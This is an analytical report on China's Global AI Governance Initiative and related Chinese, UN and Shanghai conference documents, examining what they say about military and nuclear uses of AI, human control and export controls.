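# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and Its Proposed Limits on Military and Nuclear Uses of AI

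## What does a reader need to know before judging China's proposals?

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a set of eleven principles on artificial intelligence (AI) that China's leader, Xi Jinping, announced on 18 October 2023. China has set out its views on weapons mostly in other texts: papers for the United Nations, a 2025 government white paper on arms control, and a sentence Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed on in November 2024 about keeping nuclear decisions under human control. These texts differ in subject, legal force and who issued them, so a promise in one does not carry over to the others. To judge them, a reader needs some knowledge of how armed forces use AI, how a country comes to order a nuclear strike, and what a government's promises oblige it to do.

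### What armed forces use AI for

Most military AI does work far removed from firing weapons. Supply officers use it to forecast which engine parts will fail, and intelligence analysts use it to search images and intercepted messages. The best-known example is Project Maven, set up by the US Department of Defense in 2017, which uses computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures. Staff officers have begun to try large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for framing problems and analysing missions. In these uses, usually called decision support, software sorts the options before people choose among them.

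Targeting comes closer to the use of force and involves a series of tasks. Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, separates them in a glossary of military AI terms: working out which parts of an enemy system to hit, finding a particular target, confirming its identity, and checking that a strike would be lawful and still serve the plan. A commander can hand one of these tasks to software and leave the rest to people. An autonomous weapon does far more alone. Brookings uses the Pentagon's definition of such a weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override.

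Nuclear and conventional uses of AI can overlap. In 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian forces used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The drones were conventional, but their targets belonged to Russia's nuclear forces or the warning system that serves them. A rule about who may launch nuclear weapons would not have covered those attacks.

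### How a nuclear order comes about

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send out the order. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, while the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. American and Chinese officials could therefore both promise to keep AI out of NC3 and mean different things.

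US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who once ran Project Maven. But following a single warning from the sensor to the missile makes it easier to see where AI might be used.

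The process starts with sensing, in which satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missiles. Image-recognition software could spot the launch sooner. It could also help find another state's mobile launchers and submarines. Shanahan counts this among the most destabilising uses of AI, because a government that fears losing its hidden missiles has more reason to fire early.

Someone then has to judge whether the signal is real. In 1983, Oko, a partly automated Soviet warning system, reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI could combine readings from many sensors faster than a duty crew can, which might give leaders more time. But it could also report a false attack or miss a real one. Engineers have little data to train it on because there have been few nuclear crises.

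Senior officers then advise the leader by presenting options, many of them prepared in peacetime. Software could rank the options, summarise the intelligence behind them or predict the enemy's reply. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation. Shanahan worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which gets worse under stress and time pressure. The officers may not know that a language model shaped the assessment they were given.

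The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the president in the United States and to a political council in India. In China, nuclear units act on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs. Using AI at this step would mean letting software order nuclear use. All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have rejected the idea in some form, but not equally firmly. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later.

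An order must then reach the forces, which means encoding it, proving that it is genuine and getting it through damaged or jammed networks. AI could reroute traffic or detect an intruder, but an enemy could also use AI to break in or to fake a leader's voice.

In the execution step, crews unlock and launch the weapons. AI might adjust targets late in the process, guide a missile in flight, or steer an uncrewed vehicle that carries a warhead.

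Experts think AI is more likely to be used at some steps in this chain than at others. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) concentrates on strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting, as does most of the technical debate. Official promises mostly concern the decision, the step where AI is least likely to be used.

Sources disagree about how far nuclear states have gone in bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its spread into neighbouring systems "all but certain". The European Leadership Network (2025), a London think tank, said that all five NPT nuclear powers were considering AI for nuclear operations, including functions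 that might affect decisions. Sethi (2026) finds AI already present in the intelligence, data-processing and target-identification systems that feed NC3. The disagreement is partly about where NC3 ends, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and many other systems pass information to them. But Shanahan's claim also seems at odds with testimony he quotes, in which the head of US Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making".

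### Degrees of human control

The standard terms for human control come from conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a person as "in the loop" when a weapon cannot attack until an operator has selected the target and authorised the strike. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon can choose a target and attack by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. In a fully automated system, nobody has either role. The protection a supervisor offers depends on how much time they have to step in, and a supervisor with only four seconds offers little.

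Governments use these phrases loosely, and some avoid them. Su and colleagues report an American objection that "in the loop" is misleading because it suggests that someone guides the weapon until impact. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a weaker requirement than the human in the loop that Washington promises for nuclear weapons. Others prefer "meaningful human control". Brookings lists three conditions for it: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the weapon has been properly tested and its operators properly trained. Russia opposes using the phrase in international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition.

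*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says that people must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. It does not explain which systems are relevant or whether supervision from "on the loop", where a person monitors a system and can intervene, would be enough. No other nuclear power has settled these questions either.

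Commitments to human control also differ in which steps they cover. The Biden–Xi sentence concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, one of the six steps. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which also includes the assessment and advice before the decision and the launch after it. The difference matters because a leader can make the decision personally and still rely on a model's mistaken assessment.

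### Kinds of commitment

A principle is a general standard of conduct, such as "AI for good", China's phrase for AI that benefits humanity and respects international law. Governments can endorse a principle and still disagree about what it forbids. Endorsing one obliges them to do little more than explain how their conduct fits it.

A political commitment is more definite. A government states publicly what it will or will not do, and if it breaks its word, it loses trust and may face a response in kind. No court can enforce the promise, and no inspector has a right to check it. In June 1998, for example, China and the United States declared that they would not aim their nuclear weapons at each other. The declaration gave neither country a way to verify this, and crews can retarget a modern missile quickly.

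A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, while signing alone creates weaker obligations. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but had not ratified it when the white paper appeared, so its halt to testing remains voluntary. Some treaties also allow inspections. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the State Council Information Office. No treaty gives anyone a similar right to inspect military AI.

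A red line is a specific act that a state says must never be done, such as letting software launch a nuclear weapon. Governments can write one into a political statement or a treaty, and it has the same legal force as that text. Because a red line is specific, everyone knows what would count as a breach, even if nobody can see whether one has happened. Chinese leaders tend to use the phrase differently, as a warning to others. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), Xi gave Biden four red lines in 2022, all limits on American conduct, covering Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system and its right to development.

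China's no-first-use pledge is a political commitment. Since 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances" in the current wording. It also promises not to use them, or threaten to use them, against states or zones that have none. The pledge limits when China may use nuclear weapons but does not cover what software may do beforehand.

Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires before the incoming warheads land. This would be consistent with China's no-first-use pledge if the attack were real, but launching on a false warning would make China the first to strike, without meaning to. Whether China kept its pledge would therefore depend on the quality of its warning software.

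China has long wanted other nuclear powers to join its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The analyst Tong Zhao, cited by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025), explains that Beijing above all wants Washington to accept that each side is vulnerable to the other. In July 2024 Chinese diplomats asked the nuclear powers for either a treaty or a political statement on mutual no-first-use. They evidently know that a statement is weaker than a treaty, and would accept one.

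### Who speaks for China

The weight of a Chinese statement depends mainly on the rank of whoever issues it. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, ranks the Communist Party's general secretary and the state president highest, and Xi holds both posts. Politburo members and vice premiers come next, then ministers, then provincial leaders. The study is about warnings in military crises, so applying it to arms control stretches its scope somewhat, but its advice on sources applies well there too. Chinese officials vet a leader's words before Chinese media publish them but don't vet foreign accounts, so it is worth comparing a White House summary of a summit with the Chinese one.

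Statements from other levels of the Chinese government matter as well as Xi's. *China's Foreign Policy Rhetoric Between Orchestration and Cacophony* (Mokry, 2024) found significant differences in emphasis between levels of government, even though Xi presents himself as the sole voice of foreign policy.

The Foreign Ministry usually speaks for China on AI and weapons. A statement in the name of the whole government carries the most authority, followed by a formal ministry statement, a spokesperson's statement, and an answer at a press briefing. The white paper ranks near the top because the State Council's information office issued it for the government. The ministry's arms control department handles the detail. Its then head, Fu Cong, proposed in January 2022 that the five nuclear powers discuss AI together, as The Japan Times (2022) reported. A successor, Sun Xiaobo, delivered China's statements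 at NPT meetings in 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. These diplomats state official policy but do not command any forces.

The South China Morning Post describes China's defence minister as mainly a public representative of the armed forces, with actual command held by the Central Military Commission. Defense One (2024) noted that the then minister, Dong Jun, belonged to neither the commission nor the chain of command, and questioned what he could contribute to talks between operational commanders. A Defence Ministry statement is therefore good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what the military has decided.

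The commission has shrunk, so human control of China's nuclear weapons currently means control by very few people. It once had seven members, and the removal of two generals on 28 August 2026 left two active members, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, still counted two after more party expulsions in October.

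Statements by scholars at state-linked institutes carry the least formal weight. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) warns that an article signed by an individual has less authority than one approved by a committee, and that the *Global Times*, a tabloid foreign reporters often quote, has less still. For example, Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed, which is known as launch on warning. The 2025 white paper mentions only improvements in early warning and rapid response. Yang may well be right about the capability, but his remark does not establish that launch on warning is Chinese policy.

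Scholars are still useful, because they can discuss what officials will not. Since 2019, Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) on AI and national security. Its products include separate American and Chinese glossaries, though the American team states that none of its definitions is official. Chinese participants in such talks differ in their approach. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert contrasts scholars who treat nuclear questions as part of the wider US-China relationship with those, including himself, who focus on the incentives to strike first or build more weapons.

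### Main documents

The date given for most of the Chinese texts is the day China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the English version, as listed in its *Artificial Intelligence Issues*.

- December 2021: Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of AI (China)
- 17 November 2022: Position paper on the ethical governance of AI (China)
- 18 October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative (China; posted 20 October)
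- 9 November 2023: Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (led by the United States)
- 4 July 2024: Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance
- September 2024: Blueprint for Action, from the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in Seoul
- 27 September 2024: AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (China)
- 16 November 2024: Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons and AI
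- 21 April 2025: Submission on military AI under UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (China)
- 26 July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan (China)
- 27 November 2025: White paper on arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation (China)
- 16 July 2026: Founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization

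## What does the Global AI Governance Initiative say, and what does "AI for good" mean in it?

Xi announced the Initiative in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Two days later China's Foreign Ministry posted the English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It has fewer than 1,000 words, with a preamble and eleven unnumbered points that China introduces with "we would like to suggest the following". No other government signed it, and China proposed no deadlines, reports or inspections. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, sent it to the UN Secretary-General "for your reference" with his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. He asked the UN to circulate it under five agenda items, four on digital technology, science or cybercrime and one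 on biological weapons, but none on nuclear or autonomous weapons.

### The eleven points

Four points deal with human welfare and ethics. China wants AI to be "people-centered", meaning it should increase human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change. Developers should protect personal data and avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. The initiative also calls for ethics reviews and clear lines of responsibility. Much of this could have come from a Western government. *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a commentary by Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, describes how China had spent several years adopting widely accepted language on AI ethics to look like a responsible developer. One difference is that the initiative refers to "the rights and interests of humanity" and never uses the term "human rights".

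China asks anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's affairs and "social systems". These principles would protect one-party rule from foreign chatbots and influence campaigns, and Huang thinks they reflect Chinese policymakers' worries after the release of ChatGPT. They also apply, at least in theory, to Chinese companies selling AI abroad.

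China then says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It does not limit that right to civilian AI. In the same point, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It does not name the United States, but the description fits American controls on chip exports.

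To manage risk, China proposes a testing system based on risk levels, with different treatment for different kinds of AI. The proposal does not specify how many levels there would be, who would do the testing or what would happen to a system that failed. Huang considers this part consistent with American, British and EU proposals and a promising basis for cooperation. The initiative also encourages using AI to guard against AI risks.

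The two points on institutions concern who makes the rules. China wants governments to proceed gradually and by consensus, respecting differences between national policies, and it wants developing countries to have a larger say. It supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI, but proposes no powers for it. If the institution worked by consensus, it could not impose a limit on China or the United States without that country's agreement.

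The UN lists English as the original language of the version it circulated, but the Chinese text differs from it in places. *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024) reprints the Chinese text with a rough translation and commentaries by Chinese scholars.

| Subject | Chinese text, translated literally | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying AI abroad | obey other countries' laws and accept their legal jurisdiction | obey their laws |
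| Manipulating opinion | opposes exploiting *advantages* in AI technology | opposes using AI technology |
| International law | comply with *applicable* international law | "respect the relevant international laws" |
| Holding back other countries' AI | opposes *maliciously* obstructing it | opposes obstructing it |
| Supply chains | opposes *maliciously* cutting them off | opposes disrupting them |

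The word "maliciously", which appears only in the Chinese text, probably matters most. A government that objects only to malicious obstruction can still defend its own export restrictions as legitimate, and China has some. The Chinese text is firmer on international law, since complying with a rule is more than respecting it, though a government can still argue about which rules are "applicable".

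### "AI for good" and the sentence on military use

The point on AI for good consists of three sentences. In the first, China asks countries to make AI for good their guiding principle, to abide by relevant international law and to keep AI in line with "humanity's common values", which it lists as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. China never defines "good", so the law and the values are the closest thing to a definition. Neither gives much guidance. China does not specify which laws are relevant, and it calls its own political system democratic, so a government that disagrees with China about what democracy means could endorse the list without changing its behavior.

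In the next sentence, China calls for joint efforts against the misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups. These are usually non-state groups, so the sentence does not cover misuse by governments. The point on sovereignty would cover some of that misuse, such as disinformation campaigns.

The last sentence is the only one in the Initiative about armed forces. In it, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to researching, developing and using military AI. On any ordinary reading, "major countries" includes China, so the request applies to China too.

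But the sentence seems to forbid nothing. If an army fielded a drone that picks and attacks targets alone, or a nuclear command began using a language model to compare strike options, the government could say that it had tested the system carefully and was therefore being prudent. The sentence doesn't ban any weapon or use of AI, define "prudent" or "the military field", or mention nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons or targeting. Prudence is also an attitude, and a government's attitude is harder to check than its conduct.

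The earlier *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) went further than the Initiative. It asked countries to develop and use military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The Initiative omits the second request and the paper's explicit reference to international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought.

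One explanation for the omissions is that Chinese officials treat AI and nuclear weapons as separate subjects. Eight months before the Initiative, the Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) listed twenty areas for security cooperation. Preventing nuclear war was third and AI was fifteenth, and nothing in the paper connected them. A speech on development to Belt and Road partners was also an unlikely occasion for detailed rules on weapons. The Initiative contains no promise about nuclear weapons, though the omissions don't necessarily mean that China had withdrawn what it said in 2021.

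Chinese officials and scholars have paid little attention to the Initiative's sentence on military use. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued on the day of the launch, lists the Initiative's "core components", which include AI for good, exclusive groups, risk-based testing and the UN, but not military use. Lang Ping, who heads a national security research office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in a commentary in *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* that readers should view the Initiative in terms of international security, but her examples of security problems are fake news, privacy and intellectual property.

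### Who must keep AI under human control

In its point on testing, the Initiative calls on "R&D entities", the organisations that research and develop AI, to ensure that AI always remains "under human control". It also says they should make AI easier to explain and predict, improve their data, and build systems that others can review and trace.

A weapons manufacturer or military laboratory might count as an R&D entity, but a commander or missile crew would not. This distinction matters because a developer can build a way to stop a system but cannot make an officer use it or ensure that the officer has enough time to do so. China also does not specify how much control it means, either here or in the 2025 white paper.

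The Initiative's sentence on human control comes from the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), which said governments should require R&D entities to keep AI under human control. The Initiative keeps the requirement but drops the government's duty to enforce it. China's demand for human control of weapons is in its 2021 military paper, which adds that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. That paper, rather than the Initiative, is therefore the one to quote when holding China to human control of weapons.

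### Where the phrase comes from

The Chinese phrase, *zhineng xiangshan*, means roughly "intelligence that tends towards good". The English phrase "AI for good" was in use before China adopted it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has held AI for Good summits since 2017, mostly to promote uses of AI in fields such as health and disaster relief. Chinese policy uses the phrase to describe the direction that all AI should take, rather than a kind of project as the summits do.

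China's early use of "AI for good" was partly military. In its 2021 paper, China asked countries to follow "the principle of AI for good" when they develop, deploy and use weapon systems. In its 2022 ethics paper, it applied the phrase to AI in general and paired it with "a people-centered approach". The two phrases have mostly appeared together since. A month after the launch, a China Daily commentary that Asia News Network republished as *AI for good* (2023) used the phrase as a title for the whole Initiative.

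Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, traces the use of the phrase "AI for good" through 2024. In May, China and France said in a joint statement that they were committed to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to AI for good. In June, Xi used the phrase in a video message to the UN's trade and development body. In December, a Chinese language journal listed it among the year's ten buzzwords. The journal's definition, which does not mention weapons, is that AI should increase human wellbeing by driving industrial change and economic growth while also making society better.

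By July 2026 the slogan also included "and for humanity", words that appear in the full title of Xinhua's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026), published after Xi's speech at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Some people close to the government still regard the slogan's meaning as open. In a speech titled *AI for Good* (2026), Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of China's State Council, asked what "good" is, how to achieve it and who should act. She found strong international agreement on principles but little clarity about how to carry them out. She proposed judging AI by its rationality (for instance, whether it allocates resources efficiently), its utility and how much social consensus supports it, with measurements and enforcement for each.

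Other governments also use this language. Aleshin (2026) reported in *UN General Assembly committee adopts Russia's proposed resolution on AI* that when Russia put its own AI resolution to a UN committee in November 2026, its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, summed up the message as technology for everyone and technology for good. France and Russia could both endorse AI for good despite being on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, which suggests that the phrase rules out little.

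### What followed at the United Nations

The United States brought a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to the General Assembly before China brought one of its own. The Assembly adopted the American resolution by consensus on 21 March 2024. Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield had worked since December to win China's support, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), and China became one of 123 co-sponsors.

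On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. There was no vote, but the list of sponsors gives some indication of support. The Assembly's record of the draft names 28 original sponsors, among them Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Zambia, and no Western country. The United States, Britain, France, Japan, Russia and Ukraine were among those that joined later, while India is not listed as a sponsor. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, put the total number of sponsors at more than 140.

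A comparison of the Initiative with the resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), suggests what China conceded to win this support. The resolution kept the phrase as "artificial intelligence for good for all", but added the American wording, "safe, secure and trustworthy", and repeated references to human rights. It replaced the attacks on exclusive groups, technological monopolies and coercive measures with a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". It also said that countries should transfer technology only "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the supplier free to refuse.

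The sponsors also limited the resolution to the "non-military domain", and it "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. So the document Chinese officials can most easily present as worldwide support for their approach does not cover weapons. Li's *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (2024), in the official Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, nevertheless described the resolution as embodying the Initiative's core principles. That is fair with regard to development, but the resolution omits the Initiative's single sentence about armed forces. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called the resolution non-binding and "largely symbolic".

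China has followed up the Initiative mainly with practical help, which seems to be where the Initiative has had the most effect. In September 2024 it published the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which China Daily's *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025) presents as a way to implement the Initiative. China and Zambia also lead a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building at the UN. More than 120 representatives of over 50 countries and international organisations attended its meeting in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

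The UN has moved only part of the way towards an institution that governs AI. The United Nations reported that in 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make rules that bind governments. China has meanwhile founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

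The consensus of 2024 has since broken down. The Assembly approved the expert panel by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026 over strong American objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Russia's draft in November, also on non-military AI, passed in committee by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the EU also objected, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). If governments are this divided over who should host talks on civilian AI, the UN-centred body that China describes in the Initiative is unlikely to take on military AI soon.

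### The dispute over export controls

Critics argue that China wrote the Initiative partly to defend its own access to AI. The day before Xi's speech, the United States had tightened its limits on exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington justifies such controls on security grounds, because the same chips can train a commercial chatbot or serve China's armed forces. Huang reads the lines about monopolies and coercive measures as a response to these controls. In his view, China sought developing countries' support by presenting itself as a champion of equal access, while opposing controls that hurt its chip industry as it fell behind on the most advanced systems.

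The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since a government needs more than a day to draft eleven points for a summit. Older documents are better evidence. In its 2022 ethics paper, China already opposed "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. Huang also quotes Zhang Jun telling the UN Security Council in July 2023 that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs". Huang does not trace the complaint back as far as China's 2021 military paper, in which China warned against "overstretching the notion of national security" and against barriers in science and technology. By October 2023 this was an established Chinese position, and the new American rules gave it more force.

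China has made little effort to hide the connection. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), published on the day of the speech, contrasts the Initiative with an American "blockade" in its full headline and reports the Commerce Ministry's condemnation of the new rules.

Chinese officials reply that access to technology is part of governance. At a briefing in November 2023, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, asked Chinese and foreign journalists, "If we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" (quoted by Geopolitechs in *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*). Zhang's successor at the UN, Fu Cong, made a similar argument on the day the General Assembly adopted China's resolution. Lederer reports that Fu thanked the United States for its positive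 role, then attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI. Fu said the rule would "divide the world in terms of the standards" and rules for AI, and that such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment the resolution called for.

This argument has some merit for civilian AI. A country without computers or engineers can't test the systems it imports, and it has little reason to follow rules written by those who keep the technology from it. Lang makes a related point when she writes that the same risk troubles a country less if it can deal with it. China's interest in the outcome doesn't make the argument wrong, since governments usually propose rules that suit them.

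Gao's argument is much weaker for weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles while Western countries were restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc, so rivals can limit a technology's military use without developing it together. China acknowledged in 2021 that AI is "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, but the Initiative does not resolve the American worry because it offers suppliers no way to know that exported chips will stay out of military hands.

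China continues to make the case at the UN through a resolution on "peaceful uses", which concerns access to technology in the context of international security. The General Assembly first adopted the resolution at its 2021–22 session. It passed the resolution again in December 2026 by a large majority, according to CGTN's Korean-language report *China-submitted resolution again passes UN General Assembly with overwhelming support* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry responded that building technology barriers goes against what people want.

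## What have the Shanghai conferences published, and what do they say about military AI?

China conducts much of its AI diplomacy at the World AI Conference, a trade fair and policy meeting that Shanghai has hosted since 2018. In 2024 the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which has issued a policy document every year since. None of these documents mentions armed forces, autonomous weapons or nuclear weapons, so none builds on the Initiative's one sentence on military AI. The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026, expressly limits the body to civilian AI.

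### The 2024 declaration and the 2025 plan

The conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance on 4 July 2024. It is a political statement and binds no government. Its five parts cover AI development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life. The part on safety deals with data protection, hacking, disinformation, terrorists and organised crime. It mentions human control only when discussing the use of AI to guard against AI risks, where people should still decide and supervise.

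A year later, on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by proposing WAICO, and the conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Geopolitechs (2025) published an English version of the plan's thirteen points, which are addressed to companies, research institutes and individuals as well as governments. The plan has no budget or timetable and assigns no tasks to particular countries. Most of it covers what a country needs to use AI, such as electricity, data centres, good data, shared technical standards and trained people. It is more concrete than the Initiative in places. For example, it suggests that countries recognise each other's platforms for safety testing and agree on standards for how much energy and water AI uses.

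One point calls on the public sector in every country to lead in using reliable AI and to assess the safety of its systems regularly. This would be a substantial commitment if it covered military AI. Although armies belong to the public sector, it would be a stretch to read the point as a rule for them, because its examples are healthcare, education and transport, and the rest of it is about copyright, privacy and the trade in data.

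The plan also has no sentence on human control. It calls for AI to be "controllable" but doesn't specify who should control it. Li said more clearly in his speech that humanity should harness and control AI however the technology develops. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a different English translation of the plan, has the same gaps, so they are not due to one translator's wording.

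A group of scientists meeting in Shanghai that week wanted stricter measures. Their *Shanghai Consensus*, which the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao helped present on 25 July, called for red lines that countries could verify and an international body to coordinate them. According to Geopolitechs, it also asked developers to tell governments when a model becomes able to help non-experts make biochemical weapons. The statement came from individuals, and the official plan released the next day included neither proposal.

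### The documents of July 2026

Xi gave the conference's keynote for the first time on 17 July 2026. His rank gives the speech more authority than any other Shanghai text. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four proposals, on open innovation, security, cultural diversity and global governance, but did not mention weapons. Under security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

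Xi then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". China had made almost the same complaint about other countries' security restrictions in its 2021 position paper on military AI, but Xi did not repeat that paper's requests for restraint with weapons. He also listed what China had contributed since the Initiative: the UN resolution on capacity-building, two cooperation programmes and WAICO. He left out the sentence on nuclear weapons that he had agreed with Biden in November 2024.

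Xi's firmest promises were of practical help. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, set up application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and bring an AI weather-warning system called MAZU to 30 countries. The training is modest in scale, at about eight places per country each year if spread evenly over some 130 developing countries.

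The Chinese news outlet Jiemian published the conference's own fifteen-point document in English as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The statement attributes its views to "the Conference", which drew officials, executives and researchers from more than 100 countries and international organisations. But a chair's statement is normally the host's account of a meeting, and participants do not sign it, so sending a minister to Shanghai does not mean that a government endorsed all fifteen points.

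Much of the statement deals with subjects that had become pressing since 2023, such as jobs, AI's electricity use, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. It calls for clear limits on what agents may decide and for ways to trace what they have done. It also warns that the most advanced models could threaten banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport, and asks leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence". In the Initiative, China had made a similar request for prudence to major countries developing military AI.

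The statement also drops the Initiative's sentence on military AI from its treatment of "AI for good". It keeps the guiding principle and the warning about terrorists and criminals, and adds a call for worldwide crisis-management mechanisms. The omission looks deliberate, since the drafters kept the other two main ideas from the same point. It does not show that China has abandoned its request on military AI, because the drafters may have thought it out of place at a civilian conference.

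Government departments issued two further documents. On 17 July, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued an international cooperation plan. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source software and training. None of the measures it describes concerns armed forces. The Cyberspace Administration also issued an initiative on governing AI agents. Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, that the initiative has a section on respecting different models of governance.

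The table compares the five texts that set out principles or rules.

| Text | Military use | Nuclear weapons | Human control | Role of the UN | Technology barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | People decide and supervise when AI is used against AI risks | Main channel | Avoid them |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI should be "controllable" | Main channel | Reduce and eliminate them |
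| Xi's keynote, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI always under human control | "Important role" | Oppose "overstretching" national security |
| Chair's Statement, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI always under human control | "Central role" | Keep supply chains stable and competition fair |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Excluded | Excluded, as a military use | Human-centred approach | Work towards convergence with the UN process | Create an open and non-discriminatory environment |

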